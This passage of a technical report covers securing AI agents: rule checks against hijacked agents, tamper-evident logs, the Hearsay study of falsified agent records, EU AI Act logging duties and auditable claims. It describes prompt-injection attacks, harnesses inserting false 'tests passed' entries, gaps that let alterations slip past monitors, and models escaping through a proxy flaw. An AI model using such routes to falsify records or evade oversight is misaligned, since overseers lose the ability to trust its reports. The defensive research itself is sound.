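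A test of the rules themselves would give each agent the write permissions its ordinary task needs and then attack it. Hagverdiyev's experiment and Alhindi's scripted attacks came closer to this. Rules on tool-call arguments should stop some of the attacks that got past Alhindi's capabilities, but the DTap results don't show how many.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded against LeanGuard, the agent changed nothing through its tools, and in more than half of them it made no permitted tool call. The harm came from what it told the user, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. No check on tool calls can stop this, so a firm whose agent talks to customers needs a separate check on the agent's replies.

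### What has to be true outside the proof

Sankar and colleagues proved that if LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the logical meaning of the rules. This protects a firm only if three more things are true.

The adapter must supply true facts. A rule can't detect that a hijacked agent has altered the supplier list the rule relies on, as happened in Alhindi's accounts team. Consent is just as hard to verify. In the customer service tests, another model recorded what the customer had agreed to in the conversation, and some of its records were wrong. One approval left out the customer's limit on the payment. LeanGuard can prove that a matching approval exists and is unused, but not that the customer gave it.

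Every call that matters must go through the check. AWS's gateway likewise applies its rules only to traffic that passes through it. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard refused 2,728 shell commands because it couldn't determine what they would do. Refusing them is safe, but it makes LeanGuard unsuitable for a coding agent that works mostly through the shell. Flowsh is more practical for that kind of agent.

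The rules must also match what the firm intended. Two of the 45 rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and they alone stopped 164 calls. Most of these were attempts to change a shop order that the agent had already changed. The shop was the only one of the three areas where agents with feedback completed fewer tasks than unguarded agents, by 7.9 percentage points. The extra strictness may have contributed to this drop. The evaluator applied both rules as written, and the proof holds for them as it does for the other 43.

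## Hearsay, a test of whether agent logs can be checked

LeanGuard checks its record of earlier events to decide whether an approval is still unused, and a firm investigating a wrong payment also depends on such a record. In most agent systems, the harness writes this record. Cryptography can protect the record's integrity but can't show that it is complete or that the recorded events took place. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often omissions and false entries get past such protection and tested a way to catch them.

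### A hash chain of three entries

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ).

Here ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the payment agent's log has three entries. The table uses invented four-character hashes; real ones usually have 64 characters.

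| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Khan approved invoice 4471 | 8f2a |
| 2 | Agent paid £4,000 to supplier 12 | c71d |
| 3 | Khan approved invoice 4472 | 3e90 |

An employee changes "supplier 12" to "supplier 15" in the second entry. An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 8f2a for the first entry, as before, but 05be for the second, which doesn't match the stored c71d. If the employee also replaces c71d with 05be, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its stored hash, 3e90, was computed from c71d. Once the employee replaces 3e90 with the new value, 6ad4, all the hashes match and the auditor can't detect the edit from the chain.

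Anyone who can write to the whole log, including its owner, can rebuild it like this, because the hash function is public and a computer can process millions of entries in seconds. But the rebuilt chain ends in a different hash. If an auditor saved 3e90 before the edit and now finds 6ad4 in its place, they know somebody has changed the log. A hash that another party keeps for this purpose is called a checkpoint. The auditor can use it to detect changes to any entry up to that point, but the owner can still rewrite later entries undetected.

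### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a computer that can contact a trusted machine only occasionally and that an intruder may take over between contacts. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method in detail. The two machines first share a secret key, *A*₀. The computer uses its current key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then replaces the key with the key's hash, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and deletes the old key.

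An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the next key. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to its input, so the intruder can't compute valid codes for altered versions of the first 1,000 entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every later key and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the computer then writes whatever the intruder wants. They also note that cryptography can reveal missing entries but can't stop anyone from deleting them. The method depends on the computer deleting its old keys, so an owner who secretly kept *A*₀ could rewrite any entry that the trusted machine hadn't yet received.

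### Merkle trees for long logs

To confirm one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the next checkpoint. A Merkle tree needs far fewer steps. For a log with entries *e*₁ to *e*₄, a program hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, then the two results:

*p* = H(H(*e*₁) ‖ H(*e*₂))

*q* = H(H(*e*₃) ‖ H(*e*₄))

root = H(*p* ‖ *q*)

The auditor keeps only the root. To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the owner sends *e*₃, H(*e*₄) and *p*. The auditor hashes *e*₃, combines that hash with H(*e*₄) to get *q*, combines *p* and *q*, and compares the result with the saved root. The auditor does not need the other three entries.

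Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to this proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system that proved an entry's place in a log of that size with 3 KB of data, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach's design treats the log's owner as untrusted. A dishonest owner could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. The owner must therefore prove that each new root covers all the entries under the previous one, unchanged, and the auditors must compare the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

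### What a blockchain adds

One place to publish these roots is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that groups agent events into batches, typically of 100, and publishes one 32-byte root per batch. The events stay off the blockchain, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends for sensitive records.

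Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events. Hashes stored with the log were enough to detect every edited, deleted or reordered event, as long as the attacker didn't change the hashes of finished batches. Only the blockchain version detected a fork, in which the owner keeps two complete histories, because both histories can't match the published roots.

A firm that already has an auditor can get much the same protection by regularly sending the auditor a signed root or using a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain when the parties haven't agreed in advance whom to trust, for example when two companies dispute whether one company's agent authorised an action by the other's. The published roots also remain available if the operator fails.

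The researchers estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries with batches of 100.

Publishing a root doesn't preserve the log, since nobody can recover an event from its hash. It also doesn't make the entries true or add entries that the recorder never received. *Mandato* (2026), a similar design with timestamped checkpoints, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this holds only for entries that reached the log before the checkpoint. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoint, so both still pass verification.

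### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

Dai and colleagues first had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks keep a log that their own software only adds to, and one of these also computes a checksum over its log. The other 13 keep no such log. The model had to quote the code behind each verdict, and a model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check, but no person checked these verdicts.

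The researchers then added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a claim that all the tests had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

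Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified harness with GPT-5.5. The records of 19 of the 28 runs lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing in total.

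SWE-agent discards the calls it refuses, so these gaps mostly hide attempts rather than changes the model made. They still matter to an investigator checking whether an agent tried something forbidden. The number of gaps also depends on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 15 of 28 SWE-agent records were misleading with GPT-5.5, compared with 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Switching models can therefore make a firm's log less complete even if its logging code stays the same.

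### What readers notice

An experienced reader might spot a false record without cryptography. To test this, Dai and colleagues used records from five coding harnesses that had each attempted 14 tasks twice. Three models read the records, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the agent's code changes.

The models were good at working out what had gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When they were given only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs.

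The models were much worse at judging whether the record could be trusted. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that had never happened. The models judged each version without seeing the other. The table also gives the verdicts of a human panel, with three people voting on each record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
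|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most altered records, but it also flagged two in five genuine ones. Sonnet 5 did best overall but missed half of the altered records. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a firm where few records are altered. If one record in 100 were altered, only about one in 11 of the records Sonnet 5 flagged would actually be altered, and about one in 50 of those Gemini flagged.

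Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more honest records than incomplete ones. Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with the invented claim about the tests, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the claim as the agent's own report every time. A firm that uses a model to summarise its logs could therefore repeat a false entry that the same model would have rejected if asked to check it.

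Each model also had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark those that had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overstated the share with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### A second ledger outside the harness

Firms have long checked their own books against the bank's statement to find errors. Dai and colleagues applied the same idea to agents. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a recorder outside the harness at each of these two points. One logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Together, the logs form a ledger that the harness cannot write to.

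An ordinary program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- If a message is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness left it out.
- If a message is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it.

The harness writes some text that never passes between it and the model, such as a note that it didn't run an action. The program needs a short list of exemptions for such text, but an exemption written after seeing the results could hide false alarms. The researchers therefore fixed all the rules and exemptions before a new set of runs with GPT-5.5. The table compares these runs with an earlier set, for which the researchers added some exemptions after reading the records.

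| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The first row is the best evidence. In the third row, the single false alarm becomes 37 if the program uses only the exemptions named in advance. The second row needs a smaller correction, because the scoring program chosen beforehand couldn't properly read one harness's database and missed five of the 52 alterations. The program also correctly reported missing messages in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. The researchers first discovered that fault through this comparison.

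When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one, so the absence of false alarms wasn't due to rules too lenient to flag anything.

Hearsay also tested whether a model given the rules and the ledger could add false entries that would pass. The original program missed 35 of the model's 100 attempts, all through one gap. After a one-line repair, the program caught all 50 attempts in the second round, when the attacking model knew about the repair. But the repair also caused the program to wrongly flag 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

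A harness might pass false results to the model as well as the auditor. In another test, the researchers changed the output of failing tests so that both the model and the record received a pass. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The other recorder had logged each test program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The ledger needs both recorders because the traffic log alone would miss this kind of change.

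The second ledger added only about a millisecond to each model call and took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. Most of that space held repeated copies, and the researchers calculate that 1.08 times as much would be enough.

### What the second ledger misses

The comparison works only if the harness cannot bypass the recorders. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers ensured this by blocking every network route except the one through the recorder. A payment agent with a second connection to the bank could make payments that appear in neither the agent's log nor the recorder's.

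The ledger can miss alterations even when nothing can bypass it. The harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so that result isn't in the log of model traffic. The other recorder logs the program's exit code but not its output. One of the two missed alterations in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs was to a last tool result. The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes.

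A match shows only that the model wrote a sentence, which may be false. If the payment agent's model writes "Khan approved invoice 4471", both accounts will contain the claim, whether or not Khan approved anything. The firm has to check the approvals table to find out. When agents work in a team, the firm also needs to know which agent made a call, for example from the badges that seL4 attaches.

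The operator who runs the recorders could rewrite the ledger too. Checkpoints would protect older entries from later changes, but they wouldn't stop an operator from recording false entries in the first place. The company that provides the model has its own copy of the conversation, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A firm that has its provider delete conversations for privacy can't make this comparison.

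All these tests used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. An office agent acts mostly through outside services, so a list of programs and files would show less of what it did. The bank's statement would be a better second record for the payment agent.

### Personal data in full logs

Settling a dispute about any step requires a log that contains a lot of information. The payment agent's ledger would hold every supplier email, bank detail and internal note the agent read, and the harness's record would duplicate most of it. Under FIDES's reader labels, only people allowed to read everything in a run could read its full log, which might exclude the auditor.

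Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to chain a hash of the sensitive text and store the encrypted text separately. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, erases the encrypted text after a set period but keeps the log entry, which contains the hash and the decision. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the system allowed a certain call at a certain time. *Mandato* likewise logs only hashes of sensitive arguments.

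A plain hash doesn't hide a value that somebody can guess. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. The system therefore has to add a long random value before hashing and delete the random value along with the text.

Encryption also lets the firm disclose a few entries at a time. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The recorder derives these keys from a master key for the batch, so deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event if someone still has the master key and can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the keys satisfies the GDPR's erasure rules, since this depends partly on how much the remaining metadata reveals.

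Once the text is erased, an auditor can no longer compare the two accounts. A firm could compare them soon after each task, keep the result, and erase the text on schedule, but it would still lose the evidence for any question raised later.

### Logging under load

Entries can also disappear because several programs write at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system where separate components propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. When the system handled one action at a time, the log was complete. With several writers, it silently lost records:

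| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed the fault by making the programs take turns, writing each record in a single operation and waiting until it was on the disk. No records were then lost in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay is worth accepting for a payment function that must log before it pays, because otherwise a payment could go out and its record be lost. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids the conflict by sending all events through one writer, and its hashing and batching take about 48 microseconds per event.

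A long log can also slow the agent down. Jing's system searches its log before it acts, for example to check whether somebody has already used an approval. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that size within a month or two. Searching backwards cut the time for recent records to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly submitting very old approvals, so a busy system needs an index.

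Jing's program also skipped damaged lines without warning when it read the log. A separate check has to count them, or an auditor may mistake an incomplete log for a complete one.

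## Turning the EU logging duty into claims an auditor can settle

From December 2027, the EU's 2024 AI Act will require some AI systems to log what they do. The Act sets out what these systems must be able to record and how long firms must keep the logs, but it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular statement about a system, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a way to rewrite such statements so that an auditor can test them.

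### What the AI Act requires

The logging duty covers high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The duty would cover an agent that ranked job applicants, but probably not the payment agent, because paying suppliers isn't an Annex III use.

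The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help firms identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 covers the provider, which develops the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, which uses it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period.

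The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

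These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of the logging and oversight rules. For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit these duties where other product laws already give equal protection.

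Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Developers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

### Standards still in draft

Technical standards could fill in the detail that the Act leaves out. If a firm follows a European standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, regulators presume that the firm meets the requirements the standard covers. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the main logging standards were still unfinished in September 2026:

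- ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage.
- prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging, was awaiting approval.
- AIMS, a design for giving agents identities and permissions, was a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

The researchers had no access to the text of the first two, so these may be more specific than the Act. AIMS creates no legal duty, but it does require audit records that reveal tampering, and it lists seven fields that each record must contain. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum and show that an agent sent an email without showing who received it.

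### Why a duty to log doesn't settle a claim

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to the logging rules. One of its examples is a system that helps a firm decide which employees to promote. For this system, AESIA suggests recording who did what and when, each candidate's profile and scores, the final decision and the reasons for it. But it leaves each organisation to work out which records it needs.

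The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identities of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. An auditor can therefore check that two names are logged for each match, but can't tell from the names alone whether the second person did more than accept the first person's answer.

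For other high-risk systems, the Act gives only the general purposes of the log, understandably, since no law could list the right records for every hospital, bank and employer. A firm can therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to prove what it tells its customers.

### Rewriting the claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable if it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The approach comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

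The researchers' example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The table shows how the researchers rewrite this claim, next to the payment agent's approval rule rewritten in the same way.

| | Email claim | Payment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person approved this recipient and this file before the agent sent it | Version 1: a manager approved this invoice, payee and amount, and no earlier payment used the approval |
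| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 | Payments the agent made in March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent's log; approvals logged by the authorization server; deliveries logged by the mail gateway | Agent's log; approvals logged by the accounts system; the bank's statement |

The authorization server issues permissions, called grants. All the firm's outgoing email passes through the mail gateway. Policy P-7 identifies each file by its hash, so an approval for one document doesn't cover an altered copy.

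Both claims can use the same rule for the verdict:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy.
- Supported: the records capture every covered action, and all of them complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither. The auditor then names the missing record.

If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should record it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the grant may have existed and its record disappeared.

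The rewritten email claim is much narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. The agent could paste a confidential contract into the body of a message without violating P-7. A customer who read only "a person approves every external email" would expect the firm to prevent that. Writing the claim out in full at least lets the customer notice the gap and ask for a broader policy.

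### One claim and five states of the evidence

The researchers then consider what an auditor could conclude from different sets of records. They invented the records to teach the method and didn't run an agent.

| State | Agent's log | Approvals | Deliveries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not supplied; only the agent's settings | Not supplied | Not supplied | Claim undecidable |
| B | Names a grant | Grant for the same recipient and file | Same recipient and file | This email complied |
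| C | Shows a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Email delivered | Claim contradicted |
| D | Names no grant | Lost for that hour | Can't show approval | This email undecidable |
| E | Three emails; signatures valid | No grant for a fourth email | Four emails | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the settings show that the agent can email any address and that the firm has switched on an approval step, but they don't show what the agent did in March.

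In State B, the server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. Three separately written records agree about this one email, but the firm needs the same kind of evidence for every email.

In state C, the user clicked to confirm an email to a press address, but the authorization server issued no grant for it. Under the IETF draft, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The email therefore broke P-7, and one violation is enough to contradict the whole claim. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the verdict establishes only that it broke the policy, not what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

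In state D, a storage migration destroyed the approval records for the hour in question. The auditor can't call the email a violation, because the user may have approved it. In state E, the fourth email came from the agent's account, but a person might have sent it from the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

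None of the five states supports the claim. To support it, the auditor would have to match every delivery the agent made in March to a valid grant.

An undecidable verdict can benefit a firm that loses its records. If the firm in state C had also lost its approvals log, the auditor could no longer establish a violation. The researchers recommend reporting the loss as a separate finding but leave open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle this in the contract by treating a missing record as a breach.

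The AI Act gives only limited help with this. Its retention rules cover logs that the AI system generates. The approvals and deliveries come from other programs, so the rules may not cover them unless those programs count as part of the system. The six-month minimum is also short for an audit, since a firm that kept its March logs for only that long would have none of them left by October.

### Two histories with the same records

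*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* supports its method with a short proof. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The rule can use only the records. Write *R*(*w*) for the records that a possible history *w* leaves behind, and suppose that two histories leave the same ones:

*R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂), where the claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂.

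The rule has the same input in *w*₁ and *w*₂, so it must return the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

The researchers use this argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim like the one about emails.

**Coverage.** An auditor who has only the agent's log can't declare the claim "every email sent was approved" supported, even if the firm did everything right. If the log lists two approved emails, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases. The auditor needs evidence that would reveal a third email, such as the gateway's log.

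The record of an approval must include every detail that the policy requires a person to approve. Suppose the server recorded that a user approved emailing a file to the firm's lawyer, but not which file. An auditor couldn't tell from the records whether the user approved the file that the agent sent or a different one.

Signatures and hashes can't meet the coverage condition, because a log that omits an email can still pass verification. AESIA's guide partly blurs the distinction between integrity and completeness by defining integrity as records being accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes. A firm that checked only the signatures might think it had met all three requirements.

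The claim is much easier to contradict than to support. If the approvals log is complete, a single email without a grant contradicts it, but to support it the auditor has to rule out every possible unapproved email. Even when the three conditions are met, the evidence may be insufficient, because the agent may still be able to send email without going through the gateway.

### The assumptions behind the proof

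The proof is hard to dispute, but its results depend on which histories the auditor considers possible. The researchers assume that the independent writers record events accurately and that the audited party, defined as the agent and the team that runs it, can't alter those records. In the email example, the firm's own IT department supplies the gateway's log, and its identity team supplies the approvals.

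That may be independent enough for an internal audit. But a regulator or customer who doubts the whole firm must also consider that managers may have told IT to delete the record of a delivery. If that is possible, the same argument prevents the auditor from declaring the claim supported without a record from outside the firm, such as one kept by an outside email provider. The payment claim is easier to check because the bank writes the statement. However, the agent should have its own account at the bank, or the auditor will be as unsure about the sender as in state E.

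The researchers also assume that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents any. This is reasonable for the email claim, since a firm has little reason to invent a violation. It would be a poor assumption for a claim such as "the agent tests every change before release", because invented tests would make the claim look true. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can insert a false report of passing tests, so the auditor would need an independent record of them.

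A third assumption is that an approval recorded for an account came from its owner. Some agents can operate the user's web browser. If the user is signed in to the authorization server, a hijacked agent might open the approval page and click the button, and the server would record that as the user's approval. The firm can prevent this by requiring a step the agent can't perform, such as touching a physical security key.

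The researchers haven't tested how well auditors can use the method, so the case for its practical value rests on the proof and one invented example. They suggest testing it by starting with complete records that contain known violations, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing the shortened versions. The test would count correct verdicts and false accusations, and measure how long each check took.

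### Claims about test results

Some claims concern a test score instead of a log. The researchers' example is a tool that looks for agents with more permissions than their task needs. They tested it on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The tool scored 0.654 overall, and a rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601. On two sources, the rule did slightly better than the tool.

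The tool's score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across sources. On the source where it did best, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so a high score there is weak evidence that the tool works well. A buyer should ask for the score on each source, the score of a trivial rule on the same data, and the exact version tested. These details would not show how well the tool works on the buyer's own agents.

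### What an approval shows about the person

Even if the records meet all three conditions, they show only that a signed-in user approved a certain file for a certain recipient. The user may not have opened the file. P-7 identifies the file by its hash, which nobody can recognise by eye, so the user relies on the approval screen to know what the file is. If the agent writes the description on that screen, a hijacked agent can describe a confidential contract as a meeting agenda. It is safer for the authorization server to show the user the file itself.

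The same limit applies to evidence of human oversight under the AI Act. Article 14 concerns overseers' ability to do things such as understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either ability. Training records and the design of the approval screen are more relevant, although they don't show how carefully someone read a particular request.

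A firm can still measure how well its approvers work. It could occasionally add a wrong request to the queue, such as a file addressed to the wrong client, block it from going out, and count how many of these the approvers reject. An auditor can check a claim such as "In March, approvers rejected at least 18 of the 20 wrong requests." Time spent on each request is weaker evidence, because an approver can leave a page open without reading it. Both measures are personal data about employees, so purpose limitation applies to them too.

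### Approving each action or a batch

The researchers argue that asking a person to approve each action separately may encourage automation bias. They offer no measurements, but Anthropic found that Claude Code's users pay less attention as permission requests increase, which supports their argument.

P-7 therefore allows one grant to cover several files for the same recipient. If the agent has to send 12 documents to the firm's lawyer, the user can read one list instead of answering 12 similar requests, perhaps while doing other work, and may find it easier to notice a document that doesn't belong. But one careless approval releases all 12. The agent also has to prepare every document before it asks, so batching doesn't suit a task where each step depends on the reply to the last.

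The auditor can check a batch approval as reliably as a single one if the grant lists the exact files. A grant for "anything in this folder" wouldn't satisfy P-7, because someone could add a file after the user approved the grant. A firm could reasonably use exact batches for routine documents and ask separately about anything unusual, such as a new recipient. The user would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

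## Which components justify formal analysis

A firm that commissioned a machine-checked proof for every program around its payment agent would waste most of the money. The systems in the earlier cases failed for many reasons, and a proof would have helped with only a few of them. To decide where a proof is worth its price, a firm has to compare it with two cheaper ways of checking software.

### Three levels of effort

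The level that takes the least effort is ordinary types, tests and code review, which most programmers already use. It includes fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recounts working mainly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving things about software, for twelve years before moving to fuzzing. Fuzzing can't guarantee that a program is correct, but it works on projects with millions of lines of code and finds bugs that developers fix.

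Automatic analysis takes more setting up, but it covers every case. A person states a property and a program decides whether it holds, so nobody has to write a proof. TACIT's compiler, the solver for Cedar rules and Alhindi's check of the accounts team all work this way, and each handles only a restricted language or a simple model. This restriction is hard to avoid because the number of states a system can be in usually grows exponentially with the number of its parts. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Solvers can also be fragile. Donaldson describes checks that fail after somebody merely renames a variable, and cites AWS engineers whose releases of a verified authorization engine were delayed for this reason.

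Specialists can use machine-checked proofs to establish properties that are too intricate for automatic analysis. They write out the argument in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly called Coq), and a small program checks every step. seL4, LeanGuard's evaluator and the model of Cedar all have proofs of this kind.

### What would have caught the failures

The table lists seven failures from the earlier cases, each with the cheapest check that found it or probably would have.

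| Failure | Check |
|---|---|
| On seL4, 67 scripted attacks succeeded through functions the task needed | Rule on each call's arguments |
| A hijacked coordinator changed a supplier's bank account | Automatic check of which agents can pass text to which |
| A hash chain accepted 28 false records | Comparison with a record kept outside the harness |
| Jing's log lost up to 31% of its records | Test with several programs writing at once |
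| AWS's published trading rule did the reverse of what the bank wanted | One test request |
| Cedar's validator ran forever on certain inputs | Attempt at a proof |
| OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a proxy | Possibly a proof of the proxy |

Proof appears only in the last two rows. In the attacks on seL4, the kernel did what its specification requires, so further proof of the kernel wouldn't have helped. The hash chain also worked correctly, and a proof of its code wouldn't have revealed what the harness had left out.

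In the last two rows, unlike the others, the validator and the proxy were each supposed to do a definite job on any input, but both failed on inputs nobody had thought to try.

### Four criteria for a proof

A component justifies a formal proof by specialists if it meets four conditions: many guarantees depend on it, it is small and stable, somebody can state exactly what property it must have, and attackers will search for its rare faults. If nobody can state the property exactly, a proof is impossible. If any other condition fails, a proof is possible but usually not worth the effort.

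The first condition concerns the benefit of formal analysis. A bug in the kernel can undo every restriction on every agent, whereas a bug in the code that formats a payment reference affects only the reference. Verifying a widely used component also saves each user from repeating the work. The seL4 developers completed their proof once, and every firm that runs a verified configuration benefits from it.

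Size matters more than one might expect. According to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the specification. If a specification of length *S* costs *cS*² to prove, and a designer can split it into *k* independent parts of equal length, the total becomes

*k* × *c*(*S*/*k*)² = *cS*²/*k*.

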